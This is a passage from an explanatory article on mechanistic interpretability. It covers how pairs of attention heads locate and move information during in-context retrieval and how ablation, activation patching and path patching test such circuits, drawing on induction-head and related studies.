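# Attention head pairs that locate and move information during in-context retrieval

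## How attention heads find and move information

In-context retrieval is a language model's use of information from earlier in its prompt. For example, a user might paste in a contract and ask for the notice period, or mention a phone number and ask for it several paragraphs later. The model didn't learn the answer in training, so it has to find the answer in one particular place in the prompt and move it to the point where it is writing its reply.

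In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, components called attention heads find and move information. A model has hundreds or thousands of them. Experiments suggest that a small fraction matter much more for retrieval than the rest, but researchers disagree about how those few divide the work. Some describe each head as performing a whole lookup by itself. Others describe a circuit, a set of components and connections that produce a behaviour together, in which an earlier head prepares information that a later head uses. Distinguishing between these accounts requires some knowledge of what a head computes.

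### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends all the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next. Several of the main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 32 attention heads in each layer.

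A layer has two parts. The attention heads come first and move information between positions. A feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, follows and works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there instead of replacing it:

x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of all heads in the layer)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, which is useful for understanding retrieval. Heads in different layers communicate only through this stream. What a head writes at some position stays there unless a later component cancels it, so heads in any later layer can read it. Each head reads only part of the stream, since a head often works with only 64 or 128 numbers, while the stream in a large model can have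 tens of thousands. Two heads that use different directions in that space hardly affect each other.

### What one head computes

At every position, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what would count as a match for this position. The key is what a position offers for matching, and the value is what the head copies from there if the match succeeds. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the computation as

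Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, and d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ takes the dot product of every query with every key by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. This score is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that one position's scores become positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by V then averages the values with those weights. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so a position can read only itself and earlier positions.

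Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the numbers in a query and a key behave like independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, a typical score would have a magnitude of about 8, and dividing by √64 brings it back to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step the softmax would put nearly all its weight on one position, leaving almost no gradient for training.

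The last matrix, the output matrix, converts the averaged value into the format of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that this splits a head into two separable halves. The query and key matrices alone determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it moves. One can run a model once to record where every head attends, then run it again with those attention patterns frozen. In the second run, each head applies a fixed linear function to its input. Because the two halves are separable, a head can fail at retrieval either by reading the wrong place or by reading the right place and copying something useless.

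### A lookup on a four-line list

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) illustrates a retrieval test with a small dictionary: present:50, institute:0, scallops:84, neuropsychiatry:67. A query for the value of "scallops" follows the list, and the correct continuation is 84.

Suppose for now that each line occupies a single position, with a key that encodes its word and a value that encodes its number. Suppose also that the query at the end of the prompt encodes "scallops", and that the scaled scores are 2, 1, 5 and 0. With d = 64, the raw dot products are 16, 8, 40 and 0.

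| Line | Scaled score | e to that power | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| present:50 | 2 | 7.39 | 4.6% |
| institute:0 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.7% |
| scallops:84 | 5 | 148.41 | 93.0% |
| neuropsychiatry:67 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.6% |

The exponentials add up to 159.52, so the third line gets 148.41/159.52, or about 93%, of the attention. The head's output is therefore about 93% the value of the third line and 7% the values of the other three. After the output matrix is applied, this output raises the logit of 84.

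How far the third line's score exceeds the others matters more than its rank. If it had scored 3 instead of 5, it would still have ranked first, but with only 64% of the attention. A longer list also reduces the right line's share. If the list had twenty lines and each of the nineteen wrong ones scored 2, the right line would get only 51% with the same score of 5.

### Why one head is often not enough

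In the real prompt, "scallops" and "84" are separate tokens, whereas the example put a word and its number in one position. When the first layer begins, the vector at "84" encodes the number and perhaps its position in the text, but not that the number belongs to scallops. The vector would be the same in the line "institute:84". A head copies from the position it matches, so a head with a query for "scallops" would match the earlier "scallops" and could copy only that word, not the "84" that follows it.

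Elhage and colleagues found a related limit in models with a single attention layer. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The head relates the current token to a source token, and the source token to a next token, but it does so separately and cannot treat the three as a unit.

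So something has to join the word and the number before the lookup. The mask stops the position of "scallops" from picking up "84", which comes later. The joining has to happen at "84" or at a later position, such as the line break at the end of the line.

The prompt ends with "The value of the key 'scallops' is", and the model generates its answer from the position of "is". That token also starts out with no information about scallops.

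### Three ways an earlier head can help a later one

Elhage and colleagues use the word composition for cases where one head's output feeds another head. Since a later head reads the stream through three matrices, there are three kinds. (The word "key" has two meanings here. In the list it would mean a word such as "scallops"; in attention it means a vector used for matching. From here on it has only the second meaning.)

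In key composition, the earlier head changes the later head's keys, marking a position so that a later query can find it. On the list, an earlier head copies "scallops" onto the position of "84", so a later query for "scallops" matches there.

In value composition, the earlier head changes what the later head copies. In the list, an earlier head copies "84" into the line break at the end of its line, and a later head copies it from the line break to the end of the prompt.

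In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query. In the list example, an earlier head copies "scallops" from the question to the final "is". The later head needs that information to form a query that matches the right line.

Key and query composition both change where the later head attends. Value composition changes only the content it moves, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that the two heads then in effect form a single "virtual" head. Real cases can combine these kinds of composition. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) illustrates the Gather-and-Aggregate mechanism on a similar list. The earlier head moves both the word and its number into the line break. The later head matches on the word and copies the number, so the earlier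 head's transfer serves as both key and value composition.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't show which one a model used. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes two ways that induction heads can continue a repeated sequence. In key composition, an earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation, and a later head searches for that information. In query composition, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position, and a later head uses this to read from the position right after it.

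Composition of this kind occurs in commercial models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". They found that one group of heads first moves information from the first "Aunt" onto "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", later heads match on this mark and on the token being a name, and copy "Sally" forward. When they removed the mark only from the later heads' keys, Haiku stopped writing "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. This is good evidence for key composition in particular, since the content available for copying had not changed.

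Researchers can also look for composition in the weights, without running any prompt. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix through which the earlier head writes by the matrix through which the later head reads, and divide the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. A high score means that the later head is sensitive to the directions the earlier one writes in. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) argues that a few strong directions can dominate this score, and proposes a measure that counts all shared directions equally. Across all pairs of heads in GPT2-small, the two measures rank pairs similarly, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which are the ones researchers want to find, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. A strong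 connection in the weights also shows only that the later head can read what the earlier one writes, and the model may not use that connection on a given prompt.

### What each description predicts

The single-head description is still used. *DySCO* (2026), which presents a decoding method for long prompts, uses Wu and colleagues' definition of a retrieval head as background. Under that definition, a retrieval head concentrates its attention on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is generating. Such heads typically make up less than 5% of the total. On the list, any head that attends to "84" while the model writes 84 would behave this way. *DySCO* itself selects heads by a different criterion, the amount of attention from the query to the context. Both criteria cover only where a head attends and do not explain how the position of "84" became findable. A head could meet either one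 perfectly while depending on another head several layers below. Bick and colleagues make this objection to Wu and colleagues, arguing that retrieval comes from coordinated heads and "not a single head".

Ablation, which removes a component's contribution (for instance by setting its output to zero), can distinguish two heads that perform the lookup independently from two that form a circuit. If the heads are independent, removing one reduces performance by that head's share and doesn't change where the other attends. Removing both reduces performance by roughly the sum of the two losses. If the heads form a circuit, removing the earlier one damages the later one. Without key or query composition, the later head attends to the wrong position, and without value composition, it attends to the right position but copies the wrong information. Removing the later head leaves the earlier one's output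 unused in the residual stream. Once either head is gone, removing the other should therefore reduce performance little further.

Backup routes make both predictions less clear-cut. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model that combines attention layers with recurrent ones. When they removed a block of recurrent layers that supplies the query for the attention layer above it, that layer's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the model's margin in favour of the right answer halved. Accuracy stayed at 1.00 because later attention layers recovered the answer, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the block's effect.

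### Two tests that recur

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, and the model must answer with a letter from A to D, so random guessing yields 25%. This format requires retrieval as well as knowledge. For example, a model that knows the central node of 802.11 wireless operations is an access point must still find that "Access Point" is next to the letter B. Bick and colleagues contrast MMLU with benchmarks that score the likelihood of each full answer text, which don't require this step. MMLU also differs from the list because the question contains no word that recurs in the right option. Something has to mark that option as correct before a head can find it, and Kamath and colleagues found such marks in Haiku on a question about the year the Second World War ended.

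The key-value retrieval task uses a longer version of the list, filled with random pairs. It needs no outside knowledge, so a drop in accuracy is easier to attribute to retrieval. Bick and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B at 55 list lengths, with 1,000 examples each. With 20 pairs, the intact model scored 85.6%. It scored 76% without one earlier head, which they call the Gather Head, and 62% without one later head, which they call the Aggregate Head. Guessing among the twenty numbers would be right only about 5% of the time, so the model must have other ways to find the answer. Bick and colleagues removed only one head at a time on this task, so the results don't show whether the two heads work in sequence. Removing both should leave accuracy at about 52% if their contributions are independent and add up, or at about 62%, the same as removing the later head alone, if everything the earlier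 head contributes passes through the later one.

Small details of the test change which heads appear to matter. Bick and colleagues either let the model write ten more tokens and check whether the number appears, or compare the probabilities of all the numbers in the list. With the second method, the effect of single heads is visible in lists of as few as 20 to 30 pairs if the prompt ends without a space after "is", but only in much longer lists if the space is added. They ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B using the prompt without the space and lists of 20 pairs. Removing a head in layer 12 did the most damage, lowering accuracy to 42.1%. Neither the Gather Head nor the Aggregate Head from the other experiment is among the top fifty.

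## How ablation and patching test whether two heads work together

Bick and colleagues removed the Gather Head and the Aggregate Head one at a time, which doesn't show whether the later head uses what the earlier one writes. To find out, researchers first remove every head individually, rank the heads by how much their removal hurts performance, and then remove the most promising ones in pairs. Next, they copy activations from one prompt into a run on a matched prompt, first copying whole head outputs and then only what passes from the earlier head into the later head's query, key or value. Finally, they disable the rest of the model and check whether the proposed heads can do the task alone.

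The main reason for this order is to save compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads but about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair has three possible connections.

### Removing one head

Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with the head's output on a different prompt.

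Suppose a head copies 84 to the end of the four-line list and also writes a signal, the same on every such prompt, that a number should come next. Zero ablation deletes both. Mean ablation deletes the 84 but keeps the signal. Resample ablation also keeps the signal, but it brings in a number from another prompt, so it can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) makes the general point that mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the prompts. A head can therefore look essential under zero ablation and unimportant under the other two. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses resampling, on the grounds that zeros and averages both take the model too far from the activations it could have.

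Researchers also have to choose a score. Accuracy misses any damage too small to change the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. This score shows partial damage, and heads' contributions to it roughly add up because heads add their outputs to the residual stream. However, it can rise just because a patch lowered the wrong answer's logit, so they advise checking both logits.

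With a thousand heads to rank, some will score well by luck. To guard against this, Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, randomly flips the signs of the individual scores 5,000 times and records the highest average that any head reaches each time. A head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of those 5,000 highest averages.

The damage from ablating a head measures its total effect, including every change the ablation causes in later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the direct effect, which is the change in the output from ablating the head while every other component keeps its normal value. Only a component at the final position can directly affect the next token. A head that writes at a line break has no direct effect on the answer, because a later head must first carry its output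 to the final position.

In such a retrieval pair, the earlier head should therefore have a total effect but no direct effect, while the later head should have a sizeable direct effect. Some earlier heads write at the final position and can have a direct effect too, so they differ from the later heads only in degree. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a head in layer 24 of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whose total effect was far larger than its direct effect. It worked mainly by supplying later heads' queries. A gap between the two effects shows that a head works through later components, but not which ones.

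### Removing two heads

Testing a pair by ablation requires measuring the model's performance four times: intact, with each head removed alone, and with both removed. Suppose a retrieval task has ten equally likely answers, so guessing scores 10%, and the intact model scores 90%. These invented figures illustrate the scores that three arrangements of the heads would produce.

| Arrangement | Intact | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
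|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In series | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80 |
| Independent | 90% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 0 |
| Mutual backups | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | −80 |

The interaction is the sum of the drops from removing each head alone, minus the drop from removing both. Heads in series give 80 + 80 − 80 = 80 points, and independent heads give 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If the heads back each other up, removing either one alone does no harm but removing both does, so the interaction is 0 + 0 − 80 = −80.

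This measure becomes unreliable when accuracy falls to chance. If removing either head alone already lowers accuracy to 10%, removing both can hardly lower it further, and the interaction will be about 80 regardless of how the heads are connected. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, any single ablation that lowers accuracy to near 25% has this problem.

Accuracy can make independent heads look as if they interact. Suppose two independent heads each add 3 to the right answer's logit, while other components give one wrong answer a logit of 4. The right answer leads by 2 in the intact model, trails by 1 when one head is ablated, and trails by 4 when both are. In logits the drops are 3, 3 and 6, so the interaction is correctly 0. But the model answers correctly only when both heads are intact, which is the pattern for heads in series. If the wrong answer's logit is 2 instead, the model answers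 incorrectly only when both heads are ablated, which is the pattern for heads that back each other up.

The interaction is also subject to sampling error from the four measured scores it combines. With a separate sample of 200 prompts for each cell, the interaction in the table's independent case would have a standard error of about 6 points, so an interaction of 10 points would be only weak evidence that the two heads work together.

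Even a large interaction in logits doesn't prove that information passes from one head to the other. In the list example, one head might copy "scallops" from the question to the final "is", while another copies "scallops" from the third line onto "84". A third head needs the first copy to form its query and the second to form the matching key. Removing either of the first two heads breaks the lookup, and removing both does no further damage. They would pass the test for heads in series, although neither reads anything the other wrote. Miller and colleagues note that in automated searches for circuits, too, two components can each matter while the connection between them does not.

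### Copying activations between matched prompts

Activation patching gives more control than ablation because the researcher chooses what differs between two runs of the model. One run uses a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and the other uses a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect. The researcher saves a head's output from one run, writes it into the other at the same position, and measures how the answer changes.

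The corrupted prompt determines which heads patching can find. If it has the same list but asks about "institute" instead of "scallops", patching finds heads that carry the question or something that depends on it. If it has the same question but its third line reads "scallops:17" instead of "scallops:84", patching finds heads that carry the number. It will miss a head that only signals that the answer is a number, because that signal is the same in both runs.

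Patches can go in two directions. A corrupting patch puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one and tests whether the original activation was necessary for the right answer. A restoring patch puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If a component needs two inputs at once, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't fix it because the other is still corrupted. If either input would be enough, restoring one works, while corrupting one does nothing because the other is still intact.

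Their example of the first situation is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting patches reveal the head, the neuron and both words. Restoring patches reveal only the neuron when the corrupted prompt consists of random words. The neuron's clean activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so restoring that activation makes the head unnecessary.

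If restoring the later head of a retrieval pair brings back the right answer, that head's output is sufficient, but the result doesn't show whether the head needed an earlier one to produce it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both kinds of patch and combining the results, because corrupting patches miss components that can replace each other and restoring patches miss components that must act together.

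### Patching a single connection

An ordinary patch changes the residual stream for every later component, so any of them could be responsible for the result. Path patching changes what just one of them reads. Lieberum and colleagues give a simple way to do it. If A is the earlier head and x is the input to the later head B, B receives

x − A(original prompt) + A(other prompt)

while every other component still receives the normal stream. A researcher can also use the changed input for only B's query, key or value.

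On the list, this would test both things that Bick and colleagues think pass through the line break. To test value composition, the researcher puts "scallops:17" in the third line of the other prompt and changes only what B's value matrix reads from A at that line break. If the number travels by this route, B still attends to the same place, but the model writes 17.

For key composition, the other prompt swaps two words, so its lines read "scallops:0" and "institute:84". This time only B's keys change. B should now find "scallops" at the end of the second line and copy the number the original prompt still has there, 0. If A and B only feed the same third head, neither patch should change the answer.

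As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, the earlier head affects the output only through the later head. In the other, the earlier head affects the output directly, while the later head reads the same signal and strengthens or weakens it.

A positive result is good evidence of a connection, but it narrows down the information only to what differs between the two prompts. A negative result applies only to the direct route through the residual stream. If A affects B's query through an MLP, a patch from A directly to B will miss this effect. Tracing every route from input to output would solve this, but Miller and colleagues point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids tracing them all by starting at the output, testing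 each incoming connection, and repeating the process for the components that the important connections come from.

### Testing whether the heads are enough

The last step reverses the first by keeping the proposed heads and connections and ablating everything else. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) use a typical version in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They score each component by patching it alone, then keep the highest-scoring ones and freeze the rest to find the smallest set that preserves 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For each model, they try zero and mean ablation and report whichever gives the smaller circuit.

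This is a practical way to search, but like single ablations, it can miss two heads that back each other up, because both score low. The reported effect size also depends on how well the replacement activation happens to work in the model.

Miller and colleagues tested how much the choice of ablation method matters, using a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence with the right one of two names. They measured faithfulness, which is the logit difference between the right and wrong names in the circuit, as a percentage of the full model's. The original study of the circuit reported 87%. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%, and a negative score means the circuit favors the wrong name.

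Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those that the circuit leaves out. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging the logit differences first. Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a respectable average score but fail on many prompts and overshoot on others.

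Part of this disagreement arises because the ablation methods test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its mechanism is known. One attention head uses only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection carrying it belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones, so the connection can be left out. Both circuits are correct, but the first includes the computation of the positions, while the second treats them as given. A faithfulness score for a retrieval pair similarly means little unless the ablation method is reported with it.

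### When later components compensate

Removing a head often changes how the rest of the model behaves, which breaks an assumption behind all these tests. McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In one case, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. It was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that normally adds 2 to the right answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6, so the layer would appear to contribute less than it does.

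Some of this compensation comes from late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of an answer that attention has raised. Once the attention layer is removed, they lower it less. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. An ablation score alone can't distinguish this from a backup taking over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes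 it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. They think ablation can usually still separate important heads from unimportant ones because a few heads matter much more than the rest, though borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified.

These figures are less informative about the earlier head of a retrieval pair, because both studies measured the repair of direct effects and an earlier head may have none. They don't show whether something else supplies the missing key or query. Rushing and Nanda mention what they describe as anecdotal evidence that heads that copy the previous token, and the induction heads that rely on them, don't seem to be repaired.

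Newer work suggests that later layers respond to earlier ones even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote, especially in the first two-thirds of the model. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they deleted the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction, partly replacing it. They caution that this last effect may be ordinary self-repair rather than the same mechanism.

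Patrawala and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a line break triggered an average of 12.4 such corrections as it passed through the layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". This matters for retrieval because, in Bick and colleagues' account, the earlier head writes its information at line breaks. Patrawala and colleagues did not test whether the corrections remove retrieved content, but a study that measures what an earlier head writes should also check how much of it remains when the later head reads it.

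### Activations the model never produces

An ablated model can enter a state that no prompt would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to a side effect of this kind. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the final vector according to its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other components' support for the right answer. If that answer has a logit of 15 and the vector shrinks by 2%, the rescaling alone adds about 0.3 to the logit.

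Ablating a head often shrinks the residual stream vector, and the final LayerNorm then scales up what remains, which hides part of the head's effect. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treats the figure as a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the vector shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The paper recommends avoiding zero ablation, or holding the LayerNorm scale fixed during the ablation.

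Patching only part of an activation creates a different problem. Researchers do this to find out what a head passes on, by looking for a single direction in its output that carries, say, the position of the right answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a patch can succeed in a place the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

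hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third unit normally carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as in the run on 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. The patch produces it because the difference in the first unit between the two runs makes the second unit nonzero.

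Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, where one group of heads passes information about the order of two names to a later group, with an MLP layer between them. Patching the MLP's whole activation moved the logit difference 8% the wrong way, while patching one direction inside it removed 46.7% of the difference. When they took out the part of that direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

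They expect misleading directions like this in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, so someone studying a pair of heads could easily conclude that an MLP layer passes information between them when it doesn't. Patching a direction can also give a sound result. The same search, run on the residual stream after that layer, found a direction that removed 140.7% of the difference, enough to reverse the model's preference on most prompts. This direction still removed 127.5% after a similar correction.

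A feature can affect the output without being necessary. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied features in GPT-2 small that respond strongly to particular names. Removing one feature lowered the model's preference for its name by 0.7 logits, but the model stayed accurate on 98% of prompts after fifteen were removed. In the same model, copying the output of a single attention head from the clean run restored the entire effect. A head can therefore carry the answer even when the model does not depend on the features that seem to describe the head's content.

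### Controls for a successful patch

Wessel uses two controls that apply well to retrieval. In the task, the model sees patterns of arbitrary words, such as A-B-A or A-B-B, and must complete a new one. Earlier work had divided the relevant heads into three groups, which respectively abstract the pattern, continue it and retrieve the word. Wessel copied the heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples into one with a single example or none. With one example of the A-B-A rule, Gemma 2-2B scored 16.5%, and patching all three groups raised this to 87.5%.

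Such a gain might come from copying the answer word. The first control therefore uses a shuffled donor, which follows the same rule with entirely different words, so the patch can carry the rule but not the answer. When the heads that continue the pattern were patched, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83% with either the matched or the shuffled donor, compared with 59.5% without a patch. Gemma 2-2B scored 70.5% with the matched donor and 54% with the shuffled one, so part of the benefit in that model depended on the particular words.

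The comparison is meaningful only when the effect is large enough. For Qwen 3-4B with no examples, the scores rose from a baseline of 0% to only 6.5% and 1%, or 13 and 2 correct answers out of 200. Wessel declined to interpret their ratio.

The second control patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. In Gemma, this lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 9%, so the gain to 87.5% depended on which heads were patched. In Llama, patching random heads raised accuracy from 59.5% to 66.5%, so a gain of a few points there would be weak evidence for the circuit. This control is fairly lenient because a random head may write very little at the patched position. Choosing random heads from the same layers as the circuit's heads, with outputs of similar size, would be stricter.

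Wessel also tested the order of the groups. Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 important heads to get one vector for each rule. Adding the A-B-A vector, scaled up 25 times, to prompts with no examples raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 86%. Accuracy was 0% with a random vector of the same size, which rules out a general disturbance as the cause. With the A-B-A vector added, accuracy reached only 13% when the retrieval heads were removed, but 65% when the heads that continue the pattern were removed. This fits the idea that the vector largely replaces the middle group and the retrieval heads then turn it into a word. But retrieval heads that write the answer would be needed wherever the signal came from, and the experiment did not isolate the path from one group to the other.

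## Induction and indirect object identification in small models

Researchers first worked out how attention heads cooperate on two tasks simpler than the list task: continuing a sequence that has appeared before, and choosing between two names. Both tasks require a model to find an earlier token and copy it to the end of the prompt. Together, the two mechanisms use key, query and value composition.

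### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a text mentions "The Dursleys" and later reaches "The Durs". A model that splits the name into "D", "urs" and "leys" can finish it by finding the earlier "urs" and repeating what came next. More generally, the prompt contains A B and later A again, and the continuation is B. Elhage and colleagues found heads that do this in a two-layer model without MLPs and named them induction heads.

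An induction head depends on a previous-token head in the layer below. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. After the first layer, each position therefore holds two pieces of information:

| Position | Own token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | D | preceded by "The" |
| 3 | urs | preceded by "D" |
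| 4 | leys | preceded by "urs" |
| … | … | … |
| last | urs | preceded by "D" |

At the last position, the induction head's query encodes the current token, "urs". The key at each position encodes the preceding token, so the query best matches position 4, which follows an earlier "urs". The value there encodes the position's own token, "leys", so the head copies "leys" and raises its logit.

This is key composition. It lets an induction head match on one token and copy the next one, whereas the head described earlier, which matched on "scallops", could copy only "scallops".

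The simplest version would still fail on the four-line list. If the prompt ended with "scallops:", an induction head at the last colon would look for tokens preceded by a colon and find all four numbers. To pick the right one, the model has to match on the last two tokens together. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends further back, presumably so that later heads can match on more than one token. A software bug at first hid a similar connection in the model they analysed most closely. Their corrected figure shows two of that model's induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

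### Evidence from ablation and training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. This definition makes induction heads easy to find in any model but, like the definition of a retrieval head, doesn't identify the earlier head they depend on.

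Interventions give better evidence for the pair. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained two-layer models to 99.99% accuracy on an induction task, then removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while holding the second layer's attention patterns and values fixed. Accuracy fell only to 99.98%. By the end of training, the first-layer heads were useful only through their effect on the second layer, as expected of the earlier head in a pair.

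Olsson and colleagues tested the role of the keys by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The mixing supplies the information about the previous token that a previous-token head would otherwise have to write. Ordinary one-layer models never develop induction heads and gain little from a long context. With smeared keys, one-layer models learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training than they did with ordinary keys.

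Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text and the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the gap rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same period. Over that period, one model became better at finishing "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". Copying from context would produce both changes, the second because every earlier "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley".

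Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the timing alone could have another explanation, since models may learn composition in general at this point, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. Their ablations are more convincing because removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain from context. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, so their evidence there is mainly correlational.

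Even a two-layer model can learn similar copying tasks through different mechanisms. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained models to copy either the first or the last token of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. When both tasks were equally common throughout training, only 22 of 100 models learned them. In those models, restoring the input to the second attention layer's keys was enough to recover both tasks. When copying the last token dominated early training, all 100 models learned both tasks but mostly used the second layer's MLP to copy the last token. Ablating the second attention layer in these models left accuracy at 99.1% for the last token and 2.1% for the first. Induction-like behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model uses any particular pair of heads.

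### Why a single layer must be so large

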